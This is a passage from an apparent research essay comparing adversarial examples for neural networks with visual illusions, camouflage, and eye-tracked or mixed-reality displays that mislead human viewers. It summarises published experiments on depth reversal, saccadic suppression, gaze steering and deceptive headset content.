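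Hughes has also made hollow dice that look like ordinary solid dice. *The turn of the dice* (Rogers and Hughes, 2023) reports that several dozen volunteers at a conference in 2022 walked towards them from 3 or 4 metres away. Everyone saw solid dice at first.

Researchers usually measure the strength of these illusions by the distance at which an approaching viewer starts to see the true shape. A shorter distance means a stronger illusion. In *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, Koessler and Hill (2015) had participants either walk towards a white plastic mask, about 45 centimetres tall, from about 3 metres or back away from it. The table's figures for painted reliefs come from a study by Rogers and Gyani, quoted in *Further Empirical Evidence on Patrick Hughes’ Reverspectives* (Galmonte, Murgia and colleagues, 2020).

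| Object | Change with one eye | Change with two eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow mask (Koessler and Hill, 12 people) | 117 cm | 147 cm |
| Hollow dice (Rogers and Hughes, several dozen people) | Usually under 50 cm | About 100–150 cm |
| Painted reliefs (Rogers and Gyani) | Not given | About 54–89 cm |

The rows aren't comparable because the objects differed in size and lighting. When Rogers and Hughes compared a hollow face with the dice directly, most people had to come closer to the face before it looked hollow. The figures for the mask also average over three conditions, in which people wore no glasses, tinted glasses or pinhole glasses. Still, whether viewers used one eye or two, the illusion lasted until they were within about a metre and a half of the object.

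The two eyes receive useful evidence from much farther away than that. For a hollow of depth h seen from distance D, the disparity between its front and back is roughly

I·h / D²,

where I is the distance between the eyes. At 3 metres, a hollow 10 centimetres deep produces a disparity of about 2.5 arcminutes, or 150 arcseconds. Koessler and Hill's participants could typically detect 40 arcseconds on a standard test of depth vision. They should have had enough information to see that the mask was hollow, and they saw a solid face anyway. Part of the reason may be that a smooth face has few sharp edges for the two eyes to compare.

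Disparity grows quickly as the viewer approaches. Halving the distance makes it four times as large, or twice as large relative to the size of the image, which is presumably what Rogers and Hughes mean when they say that it doubles. In a painted relief, the false evidence also gets weaker. Suppose the "near" end of the painted street is four times as wide as the "far" end and 20 centimetres behind it. At 3 metres from the wall, the near end's image is 3.7 times as wide as the far end's. At half a metre, it is only 2.4 times as wide.

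Focus provides further evidence at close range. When Koessler and Hill gave people glasses with many tiny holes, which keep everything in focus at once, the change came at 107 centimetres instead of 152. Tinted glasses that blocked slightly more light had no significant effect, so dimming does not explain the difference.

### Why the object turns with the viewer

When the viewer moves, a hollow mask keeps its false shape and also seems to turn and follow them. This happens because movement gives the brain information about depth and rotation together, so an error about one produces an error about the other.

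Take a point on the mask at a sideways position x from its centre and a depth z, measured towards the viewer. If the viewer moves around the mask to the right by a small angle φ, the point's sideways position in the image becomes approximately

x − zφ.

Now suppose the viewer sees the depth reversed, so that z seems to be −z, and the mask seems to turn to the right by an angle ψ. It then appears to have turned by φ − ψ relative to the line of sight, and the point should be at

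x + z(φ − ψ).

The two positions agree for every point only if ψ = 2φ, so the face must appear to turn in the same direction as the viewer and through twice the angle. If someone 3 metres from the mask steps half a metre to the side, the line of sight turns by about 9.5 degrees and the face seems to turn by about 19 degrees. Rogers and Hughes reach the same factor of two, and the argument also applies to the dice and the painted reliefs.

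The brain could in principle reject this interpretation, since it receives signals from the body that the viewer moved, and objects rarely turn as someone walks past. Rogers and Hughes conclude that the visual system has no fixed assumption that objects stay still. In their account, it first settles the depth, using perspective or a preference for convex shapes, and then interprets the motion in the image to fit. They compare this to a transparent, rotating sphere covered in dots, which people can see turning either way depending on which side they take to be in front.

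Hughes's *Monographs* shows one large stack of books painted in a hollow between two wedges, and smaller stacks painted on the wedges. Perspective makes every stack appear to stick out, but only the small ones really do. As the geometry predicts, the large stack appears to turn with a viewer who walks past, while the small stacks appear to turn the other way.

Observers typically report that moving from side to side makes all three kinds of object look deeper and more vivid. Galmonte and colleagues write that moving sideways or up and down makes the illusion in painted reliefs more stable, and can sometimes restore it when it begins to fail. These reports fit poorly with the view that movement protects people because each new view gives them another chance to notice the mistake.

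Movement still helps viewers work out what they are looking at. Koessler and Hill encouraged participants to step from side to side and check whether the face followed them, since this meant they were seeing the illusion. Anyone who knows that real faces on walls don't turn can use the same test. They can then infer the true shape without seeing it, just as someone can recognise the reversed street as a trick and still see it recede.

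### The assumptions behind the reversal

Researchers disagree about why the brain prefers the solid face. The psychologist Richard Gregory thought that people see a solid face because a lifetime of ordinary faces makes a hollow one too unlikely. In support, Rogers and Hughes cite evidence that people are more likely to see a hollow face as solid when it is upright than when it is upside down. Hill and Bruce suggested instead that people have a general preference for convex shapes, since hollow moulds of unfamiliar objects also tend to look solid. Both explanations could be true, with familiarity adding to a general preference.

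For the painted reliefs, perspective matters most. In Rogers and Gyani's comparison of seven designs, a simple grid of lines produced one of the strongest illusions and was slightly more effective than a photograph of a real place. The weakest illusion came from a cobbled surface whose cobbles changed correctly in size and spacing but which had no straight lines.

Galmonte and colleagues then tested which lines and lighting made the illusion strongest. Fifteen students walked slowly towards a white cardboard pyramid, 24 centimetres high, that pointed at them from the end of a dark tunnel. They started 7 metres away and used both eyes. The illusion was stronger when the grid became finer towards the tip and included slanting lines. It was also stronger when the light came from below than from above, probably because people expect light to come from above. Light from below brightens the pyramid's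 lower face, just as light from above would brighten the floor of a tunnel.

The researchers excluded anyone who did not see the illusion at the start, and they didn't allow sideways movement during the trials. The results therefore show what strengthens the illusion in susceptible people, not how many people it would fool.

The development of these reliefs also suggests how someone might design an attack on people without computing gradients. According to Papathomas and Hughes, Hughes's first attempt, in 1964, produced only a weak illusion. He returned to the idea around 1990 and improved it over many works, for instance by adding painted edges away from the outer frame, where they can appear to move. He found designs that deceive viewers from many positions, even though nobody could access the inner workings of the viewers' visual systems. But this took him decades, and he always sought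 the same reversal of depth.

### A still picture that moves when the eyes do

In Akiyoshi Kitaoka's figure *Rotating Snakes*, rings of coloured patches seem to rotate although nothing on the page moves. The patches repeat in a fixed order of brightness, and this order sets the direction of the apparent motion. In *Rotating Snakes Illusion*, Atala-Gérard and Bach (2017) measured the effect by turning a grey version of the pattern until it looked still to observers making saccades next to it. With the most effective combinations of grey, the illusory rotation was about 1 degree a second.

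One explanation is that the brain responds at different speeds to patches of high and low contrast. When the image on the retina suddenly changes, neighbouring patches therefore produce signals one after another, as a moving object would. On this account, anything that abruptly refreshes the image, such as a saccade, a microsaccade or a blink, should set off the illusion. A rival explanation is that the eye drifts slowly and the brain fails to compensate for the drift.

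Otero-Millan, Macknik and Martinez-Conde, in *Microsaccades and Blinks Trigger Illusory Rotation in the “Rotating Snakes” Illusion* (2012), tried to decide between them. Eight people kept their eyes on a dot while two discs of the pattern, each 8 degrees wide, appeared on opposite sides of it. During each 30-second trial, they held down a button while the discs looked still and released it when the discs seemed to rotate. A camera recorded both eyes 500 times a second.

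Microsaccades became more frequent before people reported that rotation had started, and less frequent before they reported that it had stopped. From about 660 milliseconds before a report, the microsaccade rate predicted better than chance which change people would report. People needed about 480 milliseconds to notice and report a real change, so the prediction became possible roughly 180 milliseconds before the change they perceived. Blinks were also linked to the start of rotation, but only five people blinked often enough to be included in that analysis.

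Seeing motion might have caused the eye movements. To check this, the researchers also showed similar discs that gave no illusion but really did rotate, starting and stopping at the times each person had reported in an earlier trial. Microsaccades became less frequent before people reported either change, and their rate did not predict whether the discs were about to start or stop. This makes it unlikely that seeing motion caused the eye movements, although the experimenters only observed those movements and did not control them.

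Later work broadly fits the idea of an abrupt trigger. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) presents a simple model made of standard motion detectors. The model predicts illusory motion both when a saccade shifts the pattern and when the pattern suddenly appears in front of a steady eye. *Dynamic perceptive compensation for the rotating snakes illusion with eye tracking* (Kubota, Hayakawa and Ishikawa, 2021) describes a display that detected saccades and blinks and compensated for them. This reduced the illusion more than compensation that ignored the viewer's gaze.

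*Rotating Snakes* is a fixed print, and the constant small eye movements that Fort and Lakshminarayanan think protect human vision sustain its illusion. An attacker wouldn't need to know where the viewer was about to look, only that the eyes would soon jump or blink. But the illusion only makes the rings seem to move, and nobody mistakes them for a different object.

### Camouflage

Animals have to deceive predators that walk, fly and turn their heads. Like expectation over transformation, natural selection favours patterns that work on average over the views that affect survival, although it takes many generations and doesn't compute gradients.

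Many animals are darker on the side that usually faces the light, a pattern called countershading. Penacchio, Lovell and colleagues (2015), in *Does countershading impede efficient visual search?*, explain it as a way to hide the shading that gives away a solid body. For a matte surface, the light that reaches the viewer from each part of the body is

L = R × E,

where E is the light falling on that part and R is the proportion it reflects. To look evenly bright, the animal needs R to be low where E is high. If its back receives four times as much light as its belly, the back should reflect a quarter as much. The two then look equally bright, and the body looks flat.

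The shading on a matte surface doesn't change with the viewer's position, so a predator that walks around the animal sees it as evenly bright from every side, as long as the animal and the light don't change. Parallax or binocular vision could still reveal the body's solid shape.

Countershading is much more vulnerable to a change in the light or the animal's posture. Under even light, the belly in this example would look four times as bright as the back. If the animal rolled over in the original light, the belly would look sixteen times as bright as the back, whereas a uniformly colored animal would show only a fourfold difference. Penacchio, Lovell and Harris (2018), in *Is countershading camouflage robust to lighting change due to weather?*, note that any one pattern gives the best camouflage only under very specific lighting.

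Penacchio, Harris and Lovell (2017), in *Establishing the behavioural limits for countershaded camouflage*, tested how precisely a countershaded target must be oriented to stay hard to find. They asked people to search for the target in a simulated three-dimensional scene. They coloured it to be as hard to see as possible in one orientation, then showed it in others. People were far better at finding it when it was more than 15 degrees away from that orientation.

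When a bird flies past a moth sitting still on a tree, the moth and the bark shift together in the bird's view. But if the moth crawls, it moves against the bark, and biologists have often assumed that no pattern could then hide it. *Camouflaging moving objects* describes an experiment that partly contradicts this. People took longer to identify a moving target among other moving objects when all of them carried camouflage patterns than when all of them were plain grey. Patterns that matched the background and patterns that broke up the object's outline worked equally well, so the benefit may come from confusing the target with its neighbours.

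Jumping spiders also responded less to moving shapes that matched the background, according to *Background matching can reduce responsiveness of jumping spiders to stimuli in motion*. The shapes that did not match stood out strongly, which may have exaggerated the difference. Both results compare one moving pattern with another, so neither measures how much protection an animal loses when it starts to move.

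### How closely these cases resemble an adversarial attack

The hollow mask and the painted reliefs show fairly decisively that a fixed object can keep causing the same error in people who walk about, use both eyes and know what they are looking at. Any version of the movement view that rules this out must be wrong.

A defender of human vision can reply that these objects exploit a few very general assumptions that are usually correct, such as that faces and other objects bulge outwards, converging lines recede and light comes from above. Someone who gave up these assumptions would make more mistakes overall. An adversarial perturbation seems different because it exploits features that no sensible observer should rely on.

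This reply is weaker than it looks, because the earlier toy calculation predicts that an attack on very many views has to use whatever the observer responds to in all of them. General assumptions about shape and light are good candidates. If attacks do use those assumptions, attacks on moving people will tend to look like these illusions rather than noise.

A better objection is that none of these examples is a small alteration to an existing object. To turn a solid face into a hollow one 10 centimetres deep, the maker has to move the tip of the nose by about 20 centimetres. The painted reliefs and the Ames room need specially built structures, and a bold pattern fills the whole of *Rotating Snakes*.

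The designer also has little choice of error.

| Case | Does it survive a moving viewer? | What do people get wrong? | What can the designer choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames room | No | Shape of the room, sizes of people | Almost any scene, but only from one spot |
| Anamorphic picture | No | Whether a solid object is there | Almost any object, but only from one spot |
| Hollow mask | Yes, until the viewer is close | Depth and rotation | Only the reversal of depth |
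| Painted relief | Yes, until the viewer is close | Depth and rotation | The scene, but its depth must be reversed |
| *Rotating Snakes* | Yes, and eye movements help it | Motion | Direction of rotation |
| Countershading | Largely, if the light and posture stay the same | Whether a solid body is there | Only concealment |

The designs that allow the most choice over what observers see work from only one place, while those that still deceive moving observers allow very little. This may be a real trade-off, or it may only reflect what artists attempted and evolution favoured. People who look at a hollow mask of Shakespeare misjudge the shape and motion of the face but still recognise Shakespeare, whereas the network shown the printed turtle misidentified the whole object. Camouflage is closer to attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector, since its only purpose is to prevent detection.

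At least one illusion needs only a small change to one eye's image. In *How small changes to one eye's retinal image* (McLean, Erkelens and Cooper, 2024), 20 people held their own phones and looked at them through spectacles that magnified the right eye's image horizontally by 3.8 per cent. When they took the spectacles off and drew what they had seen, they consistently made the right side of the phone taller than the left. They did the same with an unfamiliar plastic square, so years of using a phone apparently gave them no protection. Holding the phone didn't remove the error either.

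This probably happens because the magnified image produces the same disparities as an object slanted towards the right eye. A slanted rectangle should look tapered, so when the image isn't tapered, the brain interprets the object as a trapezium. Only half of the participants said the phone looked slanted when it was against a wall, and some of those reported the wrong direction, so the brain may use the false slant without the person noticing it.

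This is closer to a small perturbation than any of the objects above, but the attacker has to change what reaches one eye and can't do that by painting the phone. The error is also small. The geometry predicts that one side should look about 5 per cent taller, roughly in proportion to the 3.8 per cent magnification. In a typical attack on a network, by contrast, changing the pixel values by one or two per cent replaces the right label with an unrelated one.

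None of these cases shows that a modest painted change to an ordinary object can make people misidentify it as they walk around it. Researchers could look for such a case by using adversarially trained networks to design perturbations, as Gaziv and colleagues did for flat pictures, but designing them to work from many views of a solid model animal. People would walk towards the painted model from 7 metres away, first with one eye open and then with both, and say what animal they saw. The distance at which they first answered correctly would show how much the error persists as people move, and could be compared with the distances for the mask and the dice.

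## Displays that follow the viewer's eyes and head

A responsive display can change its image after the viewer moves. An attacker who controls one can therefore draw a new perturbation for each view, and so avoid the larger perturbation that a fixed attack needs to work across many views. The makers of hollow masks and painted reliefs could not adjust them this way, because they had to finish them before anyone walked past.

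A virtual reality headset replaces everything the wearer sees with a computer-generated scene. A mixed reality headset shows the real room and adds virtual objects to it. Both kinds follow the wearer's head, and some models also track the eyes. An ordinary screen with an eye tracker can track the eyes too.

### How a display supplies its own parallax

Suppose a viewer's eye is a distance D from a flat screen and a distance a to the right of its centre. To make a point seem to float a distance z in front of the screen, at sideways position x, the program draws it where the line from the eye through that point meets the screen:

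s = (Dx − az) / (D − z).

A painted disc can look like a billiard ball from one spot, but stepping sideways or looking with both eyes would reveal that it is flat. If the ball is instead drawn on a screen that tracks the viewer's head and shows each eye its own image, both provide evidence for a real ball. For example, a viewer might be 50 centimetres from the screen and see the front of the ball 5 centimetres in front of the glass. If the viewer moves 10 centimetres to the right, the program draws the front of the ball 1.1 centimetres farther left, where a real ball's front would appear. To give each eye the correct view, the program draws that point in two places 0.7 centimetres apart.

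A fixed screen still has edges and a back, so the viewer can walk around it. The screens in a headset move with the head, so the viewer can't see past them by stepping sideways. Focus is harder to fake, because most headsets show everything at one optical distance. Focus helped people recognize that the hollow mask was hollow at close range, and it might also help them recognize that a nearby object is virtual.

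### What people miss during a saccade

Vision becomes less sensitive around the time of each saccade, an effect called saccadic suppression. Sun, Patney and colleagues, in *Towards Virtual Reality Infinite Walking* (2018), describe viewers as momentarily blind, but they rely on the narrower effect that people are poor at noticing when the whole image shifts during a saccade. After each saccade, the visual system recalculates where things are, assuming that the world has not moved.

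Change blindness is a failure to notice a change that happens during an interruption. People can miss the change even when the new image stays in plain sight, because they don't compare it accurately with the old one. Designers of virtual buildings have also used change blindness, as in *Redirected Walking in Infinite Virtual Indoor Environment Using Change-blindness* (2022).

To exploit a saccade, a display has to detect it and redraw the image before the viewer's visual sensitivity returns. The table lists the figures that Sun and colleagues cite for eye movements and for the headsets of the time.

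| Event | Time after the saccade starts |
|---|---|
| The shortest saccades end | 20 ms |
| A redrawn image reaches the eye | About 35 ms |
| Reduced sensitivity ends | About 100 ms |
| The longest saccades end | 200 ms |

The display is too slow to finish within the shortest saccades, but about 65 milliseconds of reduced sensitivity remain, or five or six frames at 90 frames a second. The actual time left is shorter, because the program recognises a saccade only after the eye reaches a certain speed. The 100-millisecond figure is also rough, since the longest saccades last longer than that. *HCVR Scene Generation* (2026) mentions later work that reduced the delay.

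The same delay matters more between saccades. An eye drifting at 50 arcminutes a second moves almost 2 arcminutes in 35 milliseconds, and the centre of vision can resolve detail of about 1 arcminute. The delay would therefore misalign a very fine pattern that had to stay fixed on the retina, but would hardly affect a coarse one.

### Turning the room while the eyes jump

Sun and colleagues wanted to let people explore a large virtual space inside a small real room. Their program turned the virtual scene slightly whenever the headset wearer made a saccade. The wearer corrected for the turn without realising it, and so walked in a different direction across the real floor.

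The researchers first measured how fast they could turn the virtual camera without people noticing. Six people walked through a virtual room while the researchers adjusted the camera's rotation and asked whether anything about the camera seemed odd. Nobody could detect turns slower than 12.6 degrees a second during a saccade. At 90 frames a second, this is 0.14 degrees, or about 8 arcminutes, per frame. A saccade lasting 50 milliseconds would hide a turn of about 0.6 degrees.

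These small turns add up because saccades are frequent. In the main study, nine people searched for coloured balls in a virtual room 3.1 metres square for 80 seconds at a time, while the program turned the scene to keep them within a real area 2 metres square. The turns made during saccades totalled about 164 degrees per walk, or 2 degrees a second. For each degree of head rotation, the program did 68.7 per cent more to keep people inside the boundary than when it turned the scene only during head movements.

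Nobody in this group, or in a second group of nine, reported noticing the turns, but with only 18 people tested, the true share who would notice could still be up to about 15 per cent. The researchers asked the first group only at the end whether they had noticed any camera changes or differences between trials. Every trial included some turning, so those people had no unaltered walk for comparison. The adjustment test is better evidence of what goes unseen, because its six participants knew what to look for.

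The walkers misjudged which way they were moving through the real room, but they knew what the balls were, and the program was not designed to make them mistake the balls for anything else.

### Drawing the gaze to a chosen place

An attacker who could use a display to steer viewers' gaze would have to guess less about where they will look. The attacker could also keep their eyes away from a part of the picture that exposes the attack.

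Bailey, McNamara and colleagues, in *Subtle Gaze Direction* (2009), made small spots flicker faintly at the edge of people's vision. Peripheral vision is good at detecting such changes but poor at identifying their cause, so the eye tends to jump towards the spot. An eye tracker followed the jump, and the program stopped the flicker before the gaze arrived. It checked the tracker only every 50 milliseconds, so the flicker could have outlasted a short saccade, although the reduced sensitivity that accompanies saccades would probably have hidden this.

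Ten people each looked at 40 pictures for 8 seconds apiece and rated their quality. Five saw ordinary pictures, and five saw pictures with flickers that the researchers had placed in dull areas people would normally ignore. Viewers started moving their eyes towards about 75 per cent of the flickers within half a second and 90 per cent within a second. A movement counted if it was within 10 degrees of the right direction. If people had moved their eyes in random directions at the rate Cronin and colleagues measured, they would have made such a movement for only about 8 per cent of the flickers within half a second.

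Viewers' gaze usually stopped short of the target. On a screen 75 centimetres away, it came within 5 centimetres of the target 69 per cent of the time and within 10 centimetres 93 per cent of the time. It often moved on quickly to something more interesting nearby.

Only one person reported anything unusual about the pictures, though only five people saw any flickers. Those five gave the pictures an average quality rating of 6.17 out of 10, compared with 7.07 in the other group. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the flickers left people less time to look at the parts they would have enjoyed. However, each group had only five people, and no one was in both, so one or two strict raters could account for much of the gap.

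The method worked less well on people who were busy. When Sun and colleagues added similar flickers to their virtual room, the total turn during saccades was 149 degrees, compared with 164 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the walkers said they concentrated on finding the balls and paid little attention to other details. In the second group, the total was higher when the balls flickered as well as other parts of the image.

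Cues that people can't consciously see have smaller effects. Mateescu and Bajić (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Human Vision*, review two experiments with simple shapes. In one, people responded 15 milliseconds sooner to a target that appeared where a patch flickered too fast for them to notice. In the other, people responded 11 milliseconds sooner to a target inside a disc that had appeared 16 milliseconds before its neighbours. When Mateescu and Bajić tried an invisible flicker in natural pictures, it seemed, if anything, to repel the gaze, but they had not established that the effect was statistically significant.

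Despite its title, their article is about redirecting attention, not making people mislabel images. A person who looks at the wrong part of a picture may still name everything in it correctly.

### Deliberate deception in headsets

*The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (Tseng, Khamis and colleagues, 2022) examines what could happen if someone used techniques like redirected walking to cause harm. In two workshops, eight researchers and designers invented 19 scenarios. Seven involved steering the wearer's body, for example by leading someone towards a real staircase while they think they are exploring a maze. Others relied on a mismatch between the virtual scene and the real room, such as a virtual chair where there is no real one.

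The researchers also built two sample applications from published techniques to show that such misuse was practical. One makes the wearer expect a physical step where there is none. The workshops produced no estimate of how often people would be fooled, but they raised a problem for detecting attacks, because someone who trips after walking of their own accord may blame themselves.

*Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 21-person study by Cheng and colleagues (2023), in which manipulated sights and sounds in mixed reality slowed people's reactions. Participants tended to blame the oddities on a malfunction. The paper also describes SwitchAR (2025), a 20-person test that secretly replaced the headset's live view of the room with a three-dimensional model made from photographs. Nobody spontaneously noticed the switch.

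Wang and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 26 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro, a mixed reality headset. They told participants that the task was to evaluate helpful applications. Participants could freely move their heads and hands, and they walked between three tables in an 8 by 3.5 metre space, so their viewpoints changed a lot.

In the first task, people built a model from real blocks while the headset displayed virtual copies of some of them. Everyone reached for at least one copy, which set off an advertisement. Some did so out of curiosity, but 22 people (85 per cent) mistook at least one copy for a real block, and five of them mistook all three.

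In the navigation task, virtual obstacles such as a folding table appeared on the route. Twenty-three people walked around at least one, but only three thought it was real. The other 20 recognised it as virtual and avoided it anyway, some because it might be hiding something solid. Avoiding it was a sensible precaution rather than a visual error, so the 88 per cent success rate is a poor measure of whether the obstacles deceived people.

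A shopping task has a similar problem. The headset added logos and slogans to pairs of identical products, and the additions influenced 22 or 23 people for each of three products. Many knew that the designs were virtual and said the designs had still affected their choice. The task also had no comparison group without the additions. The researchers argue that people would otherwise have chosen each of the identical products about equally often. That is reasonable for the choices themselves, but the researchers also counted people whose stated reasons referred to the designs, and chance gives no baseline for that count.

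### Making one object look like another

The desk-tidying task comes closest to changing what people think an object is. Virtual flowers made a waste bin look like a flower pot, virtual pens made a water cup look like a pen holder, and virtual fruit made a filing tray look like a fruit basket. The researchers counted a disguise as successful if a person gave up on a task because the object they needed did not seem to be there. The bin's disguise succeeded with 22 people, the cup's with 17 and the tray's with 7.

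These failures had more than one cause. Eleven people said they could tell the flowers were virtual but had assumed the whole pot was virtual too, so they missed the bin. One participant said the tray still looked like a fruit basket even after they had confirmed that the fruit was not real.

The disguises were also large and easy to see. People read the image correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about the object behind it, as with a stop sign hidden behind a speed limit sign.

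The table separates the errors in these experiments from the one that matters for adversarial examples.

| What the display did | People who saw it | What they got wrong | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned the scene during eye and head movements (Sun and colleagues) | 18 | Their direction in the real room | Nobody |
| Flickered at the edge of vision (Bailey and colleagues) | 5 | Nothing, but their gaze moved | One person |
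| Added copies of blocks (Wang and colleagues) | 26 | Whether a block was real | Four were never deceived |
| Added obstacles (Wang and colleagues) | 26 | Whether the way was blocked, in three cases | 20 of the 23 who walked around |
| Put flowers on a bin (Wang and colleagues) | 26 | What the bin was, or whether it was there | At least 11 knew the flowers were virtual |

The experiments in the table provide no direct evidence that a responsive display can create adversarial examples for people. None of them made a small change to a picture of, say, a cat, redrew that change for each fixation, and tested whether people who were free to look around called the cat a dog. Wang and colleagues' additions were not small, and the headset did not adjust them to where people were looking.

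Saccadic suppression alone does not make such an attack work. It can hide the switch from one perturbation to another, but the eye then rests on the new one for about 300 milliseconds with normal sensitivity. The new perturbation therefore has to mislead a person whose eyes are still, and perturbations designed on a standard network hardly did so in the nine-animal experiment. Showing a series of them, each swapped in during a saccade, would probably achieve little more.

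A responsive display would be most useful for a perturbation that misleads people at one gaze position but loses its effect when they look elsewhere. Monkey recordings by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that perturbations tailored to each view can keep influencing neurons, but the recordings don't show that this changes what anyone thinks they see.

An eye-tracked screen could test whether perturbations fool people more often when they are tailored to where the eye lands. In one condition, each saccade would trigger a perturbation designed for the place where the eye was about to land. In the other, it would trigger an equally strong one designed for a different place. Both conditions would change the picture equally often and hide the changes equally well. The tailored perturbations should cause many more errors if movement protects people, but the two conditions should differ very little if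 people resist because of what their brains respond to.

The new image would have to appear reliably before sensitivity returned. Otherwise, the viewer could see it as a flicker, and results from Bailey and colleagues suggest that a flicker away from the centre of gaze would attract the eyes.

An attacker who fully controls a headset has little practical need for subtle perturbations, because they can make the wearer see a dog by drawing one. A perturbation would be useful mainly if someone else was checking the images, or if the wearer knew a cat was there and would notice if it disappeared.

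### What the viewer can still check

Removing the headset or looking away from an eye-tracked screen is the most reliable check, because the attacker then no longer controls what the viewer sees.

Touch is also hard to fool. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues found it more reliable than visual clues such as odd shadows, mismatched colours and patterns that drifted out of place, because a hand passes straight through a virtual block. But touch can't reveal a false logo on a real T-shirt, because the cloth is real. In the block-building task, the attacker wanted people to touch the copy. In some of the scenarios that Tseng and colleagues collected, such as the one with the virtual chair, the person gets hurt by testing an object with their body.

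Other people can help if they see something different from the viewer. An eye-tracked screen can follow only one person's gaze at a time, so someone looking over the viewer's shoulder would see perturbations designed for the wrong fixations. Someone in the room without a headset would see the bare waste bin. Colleagues whose headsets run the same compromised application might all see the same flowers, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. *CAESAR* (2026) presents a mixed reality search-and-rescue exercise for testing attacks on whole teams. In its user study, delaying the display affected people's performance and behaviour, but its researchers say the consequences for shared decisions remain underexplored.

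These checks take little effort, but people rarely use them without a reason. None of Wang and colleagues' 26 participants initially suspected an attack, even when blocks started playing advertisements. They blamed bugs, the application's design or the experiment itself. Some became more careful after discovering one virtual object. One participant said they learned how to work out the rest after finding the first disguise, but soon found it tiring to check constantly what was real.
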